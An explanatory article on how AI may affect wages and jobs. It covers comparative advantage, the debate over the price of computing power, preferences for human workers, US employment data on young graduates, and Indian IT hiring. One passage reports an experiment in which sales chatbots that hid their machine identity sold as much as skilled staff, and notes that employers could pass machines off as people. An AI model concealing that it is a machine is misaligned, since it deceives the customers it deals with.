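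The price of running AI models has been falling too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (A token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word.) The models are also getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for an earlier model.

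Some estimates put the cost of AI far lower than this. OpenAI said in 2025 that models did the GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, but it counted only the cost of running the model, not the work of reviewing and using the results. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space, whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra, described the model as a capable AI engineer for under $6 an hour. If that holds outside the writers' own projects, few human engineers anywhere could compete on price for the same work.

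On the other hand, Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. An employer with a simple task may do better with a weaker model, or with a person, even when the strongest model would do it best.

### Why a worse worker can still be worth hiring

Comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, explains why someone who is worse at everything can still have useful work to do. Ricardo used it to explain why countries trade, but it applies equally to a person and a machine.

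Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in an economy need only reports and home visits to the elderly. In an hour, a GPU can write 10 reports or make 2 visits. (It makes the visits by steering a robot, whose cost the example ignores.) A worker can write 1 report or make 1 visit in an hour. The GPU is faster at both, but each visit takes it half an hour, in which it could have written 5 reports. Each visit the worker makes means only 1 fewer report.

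If the GPU spends an hour on visits while two workers write reports, they produce 2 visits and 2 reports. If they swap, they produce 2 visits and 10 reports. The workers should therefore make the visits, even though the GPU could make them twice as fast as one worker. In this sense Altman's exception is broader than he suggested in New Delhi, because people can be worth employing even in work that a GPU does faster and where nobody cares whether a human does it.

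Cheap GPU time keeps the worker's wage low. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the GPU can make a visit for $1. No employer will pay a worker more than that for the same visit, so a worker who makes one visit an hour can't earn more than $1 an hour. If computing power is scarce and a GPU-hour costs $60, a machine visit costs $30, and the worker can earn up to $30 an hour.

| | GPU-hour costs $2 | GPU-hour costs $60 |
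|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report by GPU | $0.20 | $6 |
| Cost of a visit by GPU | $1 | $30 |
| Highest hourly wage for writing reports | $0.20 | $6 |
| Highest hourly wage for making visits | $1 | $30 |
| Reports that an hour of visiting can buy | 5 | 5 |

In general, the most a worker can earn in an hour is the price of the computing time that would do the same work. The wage may be lower if many workers compete for the job. In both columns the worker specialises according to comparative advantage, which ensures that her labour is useful but not that it pays a living wage.

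Offering to work for $1 an hour may not even get a person a job. A minimum wage of $10 an hour would make it illegal to hire her at that rate, and an employer would also have to recruit her, train her and deal with her mistakes. These costs can easily exceed the dollar that an hour of her work saves.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. An hour of visiting buys 5 reports whatever the GPU costs, because cheap computing power lowers the price of reports as much as it lowers her wage. Without the GPU, she would have to work five hours to produce them. This fits Altman's promise of much cheaper goods, which could well come true for anything that machines make. But if her rent and food still cost $50 a day, she can pay for them with two hours' work when a GPU-hour costs $60, but not with a whole day's work when it costs $2.

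Her wage, measured in reports, rises or falls depending on what the GPU gets better at. If the GPU could write 20 reports an hour but still make only 2 visits, her hour would be worth 10 reports instead of 5. If it could make 10 visits an hour but still write only 10 reports, her hour would be worth just 1. A worker therefore gains when AI gets better at other people's jobs and loses when it gets better at her own. People do best while AI is much better at some jobs than others, as it still is, and the robots Altman expects would narrow that gap.

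At present, many jobs also include work that only a person can do. Someone who can correct the last third of an AI's work may finish far more in a day than before, and may be able to charge for it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. The example leaves this out because its GPU can do every task from start to finish. It describes the AI that Altman was forecasting, and doesn't fit the AI of December 2026 very well.

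### Whether computing power will stay scarce

The best-known case for optimism comes from Noah Smith, an American economics blogger, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith argues that even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power will always be limited. A chip used to do a doctor's work can't be used to design a drug at the same time. If the most valuable uses of AI are valuable enough, demand for them will raise the price of chips until it makes sense to leave a lot of other work to people and pay them well for it. The right-hand column of the table shows this case.

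The argument can hold even if machines are good at everything people are good at, so another impressive AI result can't refute it. But it depends on the price of computing power staying high. In the example, if a GPU-hour sells for $60 and costs $2 to supply, a GPU's owner makes $58 an hour, which gives other companies a strong reason to build more GPUs. Unless something stops them, the price will fall towards $2 as they build, and the wage will fall with it.

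A shortage of chip factories, electricity or land could make chips expensive, but these shortages don't all help workers equally. If there are too few factories, the worker earns $30 an hour and her rent stays the same. If data centres have used up the available electricity and land, she also has to compete with them for heating and housing. The optimistic case therefore works best when the shortage affects only machines. Smith recognises this danger and thinks governments could reserve enough resources for people if necessary.

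Matthew Barnett made the opposite case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can.) Barnett accepts comparative advantage but points out that it concerns the gains from trade and doesn't determine how high wages will be. If companies can add AI workers much faster than other things production needs, such as land, each extra worker, human or AI, adds less to output. Human wages could then fall below the cost of keeping a person alive.

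In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation pushes people into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. But investment in machines also increases output and therefore demand for the tasks machines can't yet do, which raises wages. If there is no limit to how complex useful tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may keep rising forever. Wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

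On this account, wages could rise for years and then drop. Good pay in 2030 could be the first part of that path, so it wouldn't prove the pessimists wrong. Korinek and Suh also find that a shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land or certain minerals, can make the decline worse, which counts against any version of Smith's argument that relies on such a shortage.

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, whose earlier work with Daron Acemoglu explained how new tasks can make up for automation, considers in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) what happens once computing power can do all valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the same limit as in the example, the value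 of the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does.

In Restrepo's model, wages can settle at a level that may be comfortable while the economy keeps growing. Labour's share of income eventually approaches zero. If national income grows from 100 to 6,000 and workers still earn 60 in total, for example, their share falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. If people then stopped working, output would barely change, which is what the paper's title refers to. Workers in that position would have very little bargaining power, as Altman warned investors in March.

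These economists disagree less about theory than their titles suggest. The high wages Smith describes and the modest ones Restrepo describes can both follow from the same rule. The outcome depends on how much computing power can earn elsewhere and how much of it would be needed to do a person's work. Nobody knows either number for future AI. The recent fall in Anthropic's prices is weak evidence against Smith, because demand for AI has not yet made the same amount of AI work more expensive. But a company can charge less for text while paying more for chips if its software uses them more efficiently.

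Smith's argument seems strongest for the next several years, while chips are slow to build and AI still can't do whole jobs. It gets weaker over longer periods, unless something permanently limits the number of machines without affecting people's own costs. Altman can't easily rely on it for his long-term optimism, since OpenAI's plans depend on making computing power as plentiful as possible.

### When the customer wants a person

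The example also shows how Altman's exception, that people care more about other people than about machines, could help workers. Suppose that a GPU-hour costs $2 and a machine visit costs $1, but a lonely widower would pay $20 more for a human visitor. He will pay a person up to $21. A better or cheaper machine no longer pulls the wage down to a dollar, because he wants the visitor to be human.

There is decent experimental evidence for such preferences. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings, each randomly labelled as made by a human or an AI. People liked the paintings labelled as human more and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more. Since AI had made all the paintings, only the label can explain the difference. This fits Altman's reported remark that fine art is the least vulnerable profession, though rating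 a painting higher in an experiment is very different from buying it.

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor Is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*, found that people care more about human labour when they buy something to express who they are than when they buy it for practical use. This preference may help jewellers, but probably not the people who reconcile their invoices.

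Emotional support is closer to what Altman had in mind. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which more than 6,000 people described emotional situations and read AI-written replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. When they wanted emotional engagement, they tended to choose a human over an AI.

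The most useful experiment for Altman's argument appears in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). Luo, Tong and colleagues arranged for more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from either a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled employees and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed at the start of the call that they were machines, sales fell by almost 80 per cent.

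Customers reacted to the idea of dealing with a machine, which is good news for people who sell things for a living. But they couldn't hear the difference, so the human employee's advantage depended entirely on somebody telling them they were dealing with a machine. An employer who can pass off a machine as a person gets the higher price without paying the wage, unless the law requires disclosure and someone enforces it. Customers also thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, so part of their reaction was doubt about its competence, which is likely to fade as people get used to capable AI.

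### People who turn to machines anyway

Many people already take their questions and troubles to AI. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the American non-profit Common Sense Media reported that 72 per cent of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about half used one regularly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. If that lasts, a lonely person might decide not to pay for human company.

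Quality can also outweigh or hide the preference for people. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from a public forum. Health professionals who didn't know which was which preferred the chatbot's answer 79 per cent of the time, and were far more likely to call it empathetic. The doctors were volunteers typing short replies in their spare time, so this isn't a fair picture of a consultation, but the alternative to a machine is often a tired or hurried person.

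None of this proves that people prefer machines to other people. A teenager awake at two in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to. Someone who would prefer a human therapist may still use a free chatbot if the therapist costs $150 an hour. But that preference doesn't create jobs for therapists if people can't afford to see one.

Advice looks more vulnerable to AI than companionship does. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a large sample of messages and found that more than a quarter sought practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice. Only about 2 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Many tutors and advisers sell practical guidance, and their customers seem willing to get it from a machine.

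### How many people could live on such work

Suppose 100 workers in the example live in the same town and can each make one visit an hour, but only 30 customers an hour will pay extra for a human. The other 70 workers have to compete with the GPU for $1. Any of them would visit the widower for $2, so the 30 with the better jobs can't keep charging $21, and their pay also falls to nearly $1. If 150 customers an hour want a human, workers are scarce and the wage rises towards $21. Altman's exception therefore helps workers in general only if demand for human company is large enough to employ most of the workers machines replace.

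Some workers could keep high pay even when that demand is small. A customer may want a particular person, such as a favourite singer or the therapist who knows his history, and a nurse's licence keeps out people who haven't trained. But such advantages protect a limited number of people. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, and the public still prefers to watch humans. Yet only a small group of players makes a good living from tournaments, because millions of people can watch the same game.

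Care is different because one carer can look after only a few people at a time. It is the work most likely to employ large numbers of people, and ageing populations will need more of it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than four million home health and personal care aides in 2024. Their median pay was just under $17 an hour, far below that of the programmers and analysts whose work AI does best. These jobs pay badly today even though machines can hardly do them, which suggests that being hard to replace with a GPU isn't enough to make work well paid.

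An optimist could reply that care will pay better as society gets richer. The American economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians to play as in Beethoven's time, yet musicians earn much more now. As factories and offices became more productive, they could pay more, and anyone hiring musicians had to match those wages. Nurses' and teachers' wages have risen for the same reason.

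But this only works while other employers are competing for the same people. If machines take over the factories and offices, a care home no longer has to outbid them, and plenty of former office workers will apply for its jobs. Wages in care could still rise if customers become so rich that they want far more care than there are people to provide. Altman's "impossibly rich people" might well want that much, and this may be the most plausible way for his prediction to come true with decent pay.

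Those rich people need to get their money from something other than work a GPU can do. If most people earn their living by visiting each other, they can't all pay one another $21 an hour unless some income comes from those who own the machines. Some owners will buy services directly, but the people who need the most care are often old, ill or poor, and in many countries the state already pays for much of that care. Carers' wages will then depend largely on what voters and governments are willing to spend.

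## What employment data show so far

In his interview about AI washing with the business channel CNBC-TV18 at the summit, Altman came closest to saying when AI would disrupt jobs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, quotes him as saying there was "some AI washing" but also "some real displacement by AI". He expected the real effect to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years, and said people would also find new kinds of jobs.

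Nearly all the detailed data come from the United States. They show no widespread job losses by late 2026, but employers have been hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI could do or speed up the largest share of the tasks. AI is probably part of the reason, though nobody has shown how large a part. There is very little evidence on whether AI is creating new jobs.

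### AI washing and layoff announcements

Companies have an obvious motive for blaming layoffs on AI, because executives look better if they say AI made the company more efficient than if they admit that sales were poor. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale University, told Fortune that companies were using AI to explain weak revenue and margins when the real cause was their poor handling of cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

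Nobody knows how often companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman said there was "some" of this but that he didn't know the percentage. ITPro's *Sam Altman just said what everyone is thinking about AI layoffs* reported his "some" as a "significant portion" of AI layoffs.

In April 2026 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cited AI when it announced plans to lay off about 1,000 people, or 16 per cent of its staff. To check that explanation, an outsider would have to know how many people Snap would have employed without AI. AI can also cause a layoff without doing anyone's work, if a company cuts staff to pay for computing power.

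Announcements can also hide the effects of AI. A company may avoid mentioning AI if it expects bad publicity, and companies rarely announce decisions not to hire. The layoffs blamed on AI are also few compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a normal month. For these reasons, neither a list of such layoffs nor proof that some of the claims are false is good evidence of whether AI is destroying jobs.

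### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab has made the best-known case that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. Its researchers use the Current Population Survey, in which the US government asks a sample of households each month who is working and in what job. They measure how much the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If clerks fell from 40 to 35 of every 100 workers and carers rose from 60 to 65, the mix would have changed by 5 per cent.

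Yale researchers compared how fast the mix of jobs is changing with how fast it changed when earlier technologies, such as personal computers, spread, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. They wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. Their first results, in October 2025, showed the mix changing slightly faster than in the past. But Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes them as saying that the difference was not large and "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce".

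Using data through March 2026, the Budget Lab still found no significant change in the occupational mix or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Its 14 October update found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is good evidence against mass replacement, because the survey covers the whole country and the method would detect a large shift whatever employers said about it. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. The mix of occupations doesn't change if employers hire fewer 23-year-old programmers and more 40-year-old ones. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

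Executives mostly agree with the Budget Lab. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published a survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90 per cent said AI had had no effect on employment at their companies in the three years after ChatGPT's release. These executives would have known if their companies had been replacing large numbers of people with AI, since they would have made that decision.

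But the survey has no comparison group. Each executive had to guess how many people the company would have employed without AI, which is hard if the effect is a few unfilled posts in each department. The survey also covers a period when AI could do much less than it can now.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most recent test of whether young people are struggling to find work. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu used the same household survey to study June, July and August 2026, since graduates' unemployment is usually highest in summer. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. A recession would tend to raise unemployment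 in all these groups, so a rise among recent graduates alone would suggest a more specific cause.

They found no such rise that summer, contrary to what Fink had feared. They also tried a broader definition of unemployment, which includes people who say they want a job but don't meet the official definition. This added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the broader rate still showed no statistically significant increase in 2026.

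The unemployment rate can stay level while graduates get worse jobs, though, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but is serving coffee counts as employed. The survey also includes fairly few recent graduates each month, which makes a moderate effect easy to miss.

The overall figures for autumn 2026 were healthy. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), American employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. Early in the year, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had argued in the *Financial Times* that AI was starting to explain why the economy gained only 181,000 jobs in 2025, after revisions, while output grew quickly and productivity rose by 2.7 per cent. The October figure weakens his argument, because employers added almost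 as many jobs in that month alone, when AI was much better.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson's stronger evidence comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which he and his Stanford colleagues Chandar and Chen first released in August 2025, reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An updated version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and puts the relative decline at 19 per cent.

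The data come from ADP, a payroll company. The researchers follow the same employers every month from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare young workers in the two most exposed groups with young workers in the other three.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Older workers in the more exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

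Part of the rise from 13 to 19 per cent comes from a change in how the researchers measured the gap. The 13 per cent figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the 19 per cent figure is a simple comparison. On the new measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in a year.

These results are compatible with the Budget Lab's. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the more exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall in that group equals at most about six jobs per thousand, which would hardly change an index of the whole workforce. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say they see no economy-wide displacement, and total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent.

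There is also some evidence about how AI might be responsible. Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude separate conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps them do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. In occupations where it mostly helped people do the task, employment was flat or rising, and rose somewhat for workers over 40. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. A general slowdown would be unlikely to follow this pattern, though occupations where people hand tasks to AI may differ in other ways too.

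### Other causes of the gap

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher borrowing costs make companies hire less, and because the two events were so close together, their effects on hiring are easy to confuse. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations. They also found that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started it.

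Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the gap by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them. After the adjustment, the gap for young workers between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the least exposed was still 18 percentage points. It also kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. These results answer the question fairly well, but the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

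Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, so part of the later fall could be a correction. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall brought relative employment roughly back to its old level by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but the fall continued for more than three years.

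Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs partly means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. When the researchers controlled for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

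The 18-point estimate is much too high if young graduates are finding less work for another reason, such as pandemic damage to their schooling. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI. The researchers therefore treat the two estimates as a range. They also found a similar gap in occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

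Remote work and offshoring are related, because a job that someone can do from home in Ohio can often move to another country. If an American employer gave a junior programmer's work to someone in Bengaluru, the job would disappear from ADP's records just as it would if the employer gave the work to Codex. Remote work may also make employers less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the gap even in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But they also discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026. The disagreement is unresolved, partly because the studies use different data.

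The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole than among ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Some of the young people missing from ADP's sample may also have gone to new or small firms, which the sample mostly leaves out.

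Together, these data are good evidence that young people's prospects have worsened in many white-collar occupations, and reasonable evidence that AI has contributed. They don't show that AI has cut entry-level employment nationwide by 19 per cent, nor do the researchers claim this. The researchers call their results "early, descriptive indicators" of what may be happening.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

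In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report on white-collar workers of all ages. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarised it for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have had about 33.4 million if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The "missing jobs" in the headline are this difference of 1.5 million.

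The comparison is with a trend line that assumes white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace without AI, which nobody can check. If growth had slowed after 2019 by a little over 200,000 jobs a year for some other reason, such as fewer immigrants or an ageing population, the whole gap would disappear. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. RAISE US has the backing of two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It exists to help workers adapt to AI, so it has some interest in the problem being large.

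Another of the report's figures doesn't depend on a hypothetical trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A general slump can't explain that difference, but April 2023 was close to the end of the hiring boom, so starting there makes the white-collar figure look worse.

The report also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share was almost unchanged. This fits the payroll data, but the drop is small, and companies don't always intend to fill the jobs they advertise.

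### Why missing hires don't look like layoffs

According to the November report, which Irwin and Brown quote, the workers are missing because employers never hired them, not because they dismissed them. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues likewise concluded that hiring explains the difference in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations. Since 2022, fewer young workers have been leaving or losing their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

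Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts, and a quarter of them leave each year for promotions, other employers or further study. It normally hires 25 replacements. If AI lets the company manage with fewer analysts, it can hire 15 a year instead. It then has 90 analysts after one year and about 82 after two, without having dismissed anyone, paid severance or made an announcement.

If a company hires ten fewer people than it would have, those ten don't know they missed out. They have each sent many applications and received many rejections, as in any bad year. Those who haven't worked before generally can't claim unemployment benefit, so they don't appear in the weekly claims figures. Some will be unemployed, but others will take a job in a shop or go back to university, so they won't count as unemployed.

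Hiring fewer people is an attractive way for employers to use AI because it avoids the cost and bad feeling of layoffs, and they can resume hiring if the AI is less useful than they hoped. It may also explain why executives report so little effect on employment. A manager who doesn't fill two vacancies may not think of this as AI reducing employment.

But hiring can be weak for reasons other than AI. American employers of all kinds have been hiring and dismissing fewer people, which economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. This hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to recruit people at 22 or later, after university, so a general hiring slowdown could produce part of the pattern in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't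 require a degree.

There are also early signs of layoffs. Their paper cites a study of unemployment-insurance claims in California, which found suggestive evidence that graduates in jobs exposed to AI were being laid off at higher rates. Layoffs may become more common if AI keeps improving, because an employer that doesn't dismiss anyone can shrink only as fast as people leave.

### Pay

Employers could also respond to AI by paying people less. The payroll data show little sign of this, as base salaries grew at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But the data exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations.

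Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found nearly the opposite. The two, from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and used Claude conversations to identify where people use AI most. After 2023, real wage growth in these occupations declined by 6.7 per cent, with no detectable effect on employment. They concluded that companies were taking the gains from AI through lower pay rather than fewer workers. This would fit Altman's warning to investors that AI weakens labour's bargaining power.

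The details make that conclusion doubtful. The decline was largest for service workers, at 24.3 per cent, and top earners had no significant decline, although the highest-paid office workers do many of the tasks that AI does best. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, so some slowdown was likely afterwards even without AI. The employment result also covers workers of all ages, so it could easily hide a fall among people in their early twenties.

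### Evidence of new jobs

Altman promised new and better things to do as well as disruption, but the data are much weaker on the new work than on the disruption. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warned in 2026 that standard statistics are poor at capturing jobs that emerge from new technologies. The payroll study, for example, sorts workers into occupational categories from 2010, so someone whose job is to check the work of AI agents has to go into an older category, perhaps as a software developer or a clerk. Measures of AI exposure have the same problem because they start from the tasks of existing occupations.

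The jobs AI may have removed are easier to count than the ones it has created. Altman's critics can't treat the lack of a count of new jobs as proof that there are none, but without that count, nobody can yet say that new jobs are making up for the missing ones.

There is plenty of evidence that employers want new skills. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, that demand for "AI fluency" has risen elevenfold since 2022, from almost nothing. But demand for a skill can rise without adding jobs. An accountancy firm that starts asking applicants for experience with AI may still be advertising the same number of accountancy jobs.

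McKinsey also forecasts that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, with about 60 per cent of the growth in the best-paid two fifths of jobs. This resembles Altman's prediction, but it is only a forecast, and much of the growth is in healthcare, construction and management, which would probably need more people anyway in an ageing country. Those jobs could employ people displaced by AI even if AI created none of them. McKinsey expects only about one in seven of the workers who need to change occupation to be able to do so with little or no retraining.

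The electricians and builders who construct data centres, whom Altman cited in March, are still the clearest examples of people whose work exists because of AI. Employment of workers over 40 has also risen modestly in occupations where people use AI as a helper. This is encouraging, though these occupations already existed and the workers already have experience.

If the boom in small businesses that Altman expects happens, some of the new companies may hire the young people whom ADP's larger customers don't. However, the early research that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people than other start-ups, and that their employees are more technical and more senior. Young people who can't get a first job at a larger company are therefore unlikely to find it easier to get one at an AI start-up.

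## What the claim means for workers in India

India sells much of the office work that American companies outsource. When one of those companies gives a task to Codex, a job may disappear in Bengaluru without the loss showing up in American payroll data. In India, where Altman promised new and better things to do, millions of young people are looking for a first job and most workers have no employer to pay them severance. India's biggest IT companies were still adding staff in late 2026, though slowly. New work will probably appear in India too, but there is less reason than in a rich country to expect it to be better.

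### Who works in India, and how

About 616 million people were working in India in 2025, according to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026). Agriculture employed 43 per cent of them. Self-employed people, including small farmers and street vendors, made up 56.2 per cent of all workers. Another 20.2 per cent did casual labour, and 23.6 per cent had a regular wage or salary.

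The official unemployment rate for 2025 was 3.1 per cent, but this measure counts people as employed if they worked for 30 days, even if they spent most of the year looking for work. A stricter measure, based on a single week, gave 4.9 per cent in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *India’s October Jobless Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (2026). Neither rate is a good measure of hardship, because people without savings or benefits have to take whatever work they can find.

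Unemployment is higher among young people. On the generous measure, 9.9 per cent of people aged 15 to 29 in the labour force were unemployed, rising to 13.6 per cent in cities. A quarter of everyone in that age group was not working, studying or training.

The jobs most exposed to AI are a small part of India's workforce. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, counts 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023 and another 2 to 2.5 million in customer service. Its figure of 13 per cent for technology services' share of the total workforce can't be right, because that would be 80 million people. Eight million is 1.3 per cent, so the report may have a misplaced decimal point.

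These software jobs make up over 30 per cent of white-collar employment by NITI Aayog's estimate, and many Indian families hope an engineering degree will lead to one. The people who hold them pay drivers, cooks, builders and landlords, who would lose income if the jobs disappeared.

Few of these people have much protection. Even among salaried workers, 58.2 per cent had no written contract in 2025 and 51.7 per cent had none of the social security benefits the survey asked about, according to Infinity Compliance's *Unemployment rate falls to 3.1% in 2025; labour participation and wages improve*. New labour codes require employers to provide appointment letters and extend social security, but such rules take time to take effect in very small businesses. India's main unemployment insurance scheme has paid half of a worker's average earnings for up to 90 days. It covers only insured employees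 below a wage ceiling, so it excludes the self-employed and most experienced software engineers.

### Hiring at the big IT companies

TCS, India's largest IT company and OpenAI's partner, announced in July 2025 that it would lay off about 12,000 people. The Tribune's *TCS workforce count dips by 20,000 in 2nd quarter* reported that the company's headcount fell from 613,069 to 593,314 between June and September. TCS said it had "released" only about 6,000 people, mostly in middle and senior positions. People Matters reported that a union, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate, accused TCS of playing down the layoffs.

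Both figures could be correct. TCS's attrition rate is about 13 per cent a year, so around 20,000 people leave in an ordinary quarter. If the company dismissed 6,000 and didn't replace most of the others who left, its headcount would fall by roughly the union's figure. But if managers pressed some people to resign, the company might have counted them as ordinary leavers, and its figure would be too low.

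TCS's workforce has since started growing again. The company had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, after three quarters of increases, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). That is still about 15,000 fewer than in June 2025.

The five largest companies together added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. This apparent recovery is mostly due to TCS, whose cuts were the main reason the 2025 total was so low and which added 13,537 people in 2026. Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra added only about 2,500 combined. Infosys added 4,480 in the September quarter and Tech Mahindra 1,928, while Wipro shrank considerably. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) gives the company figures.

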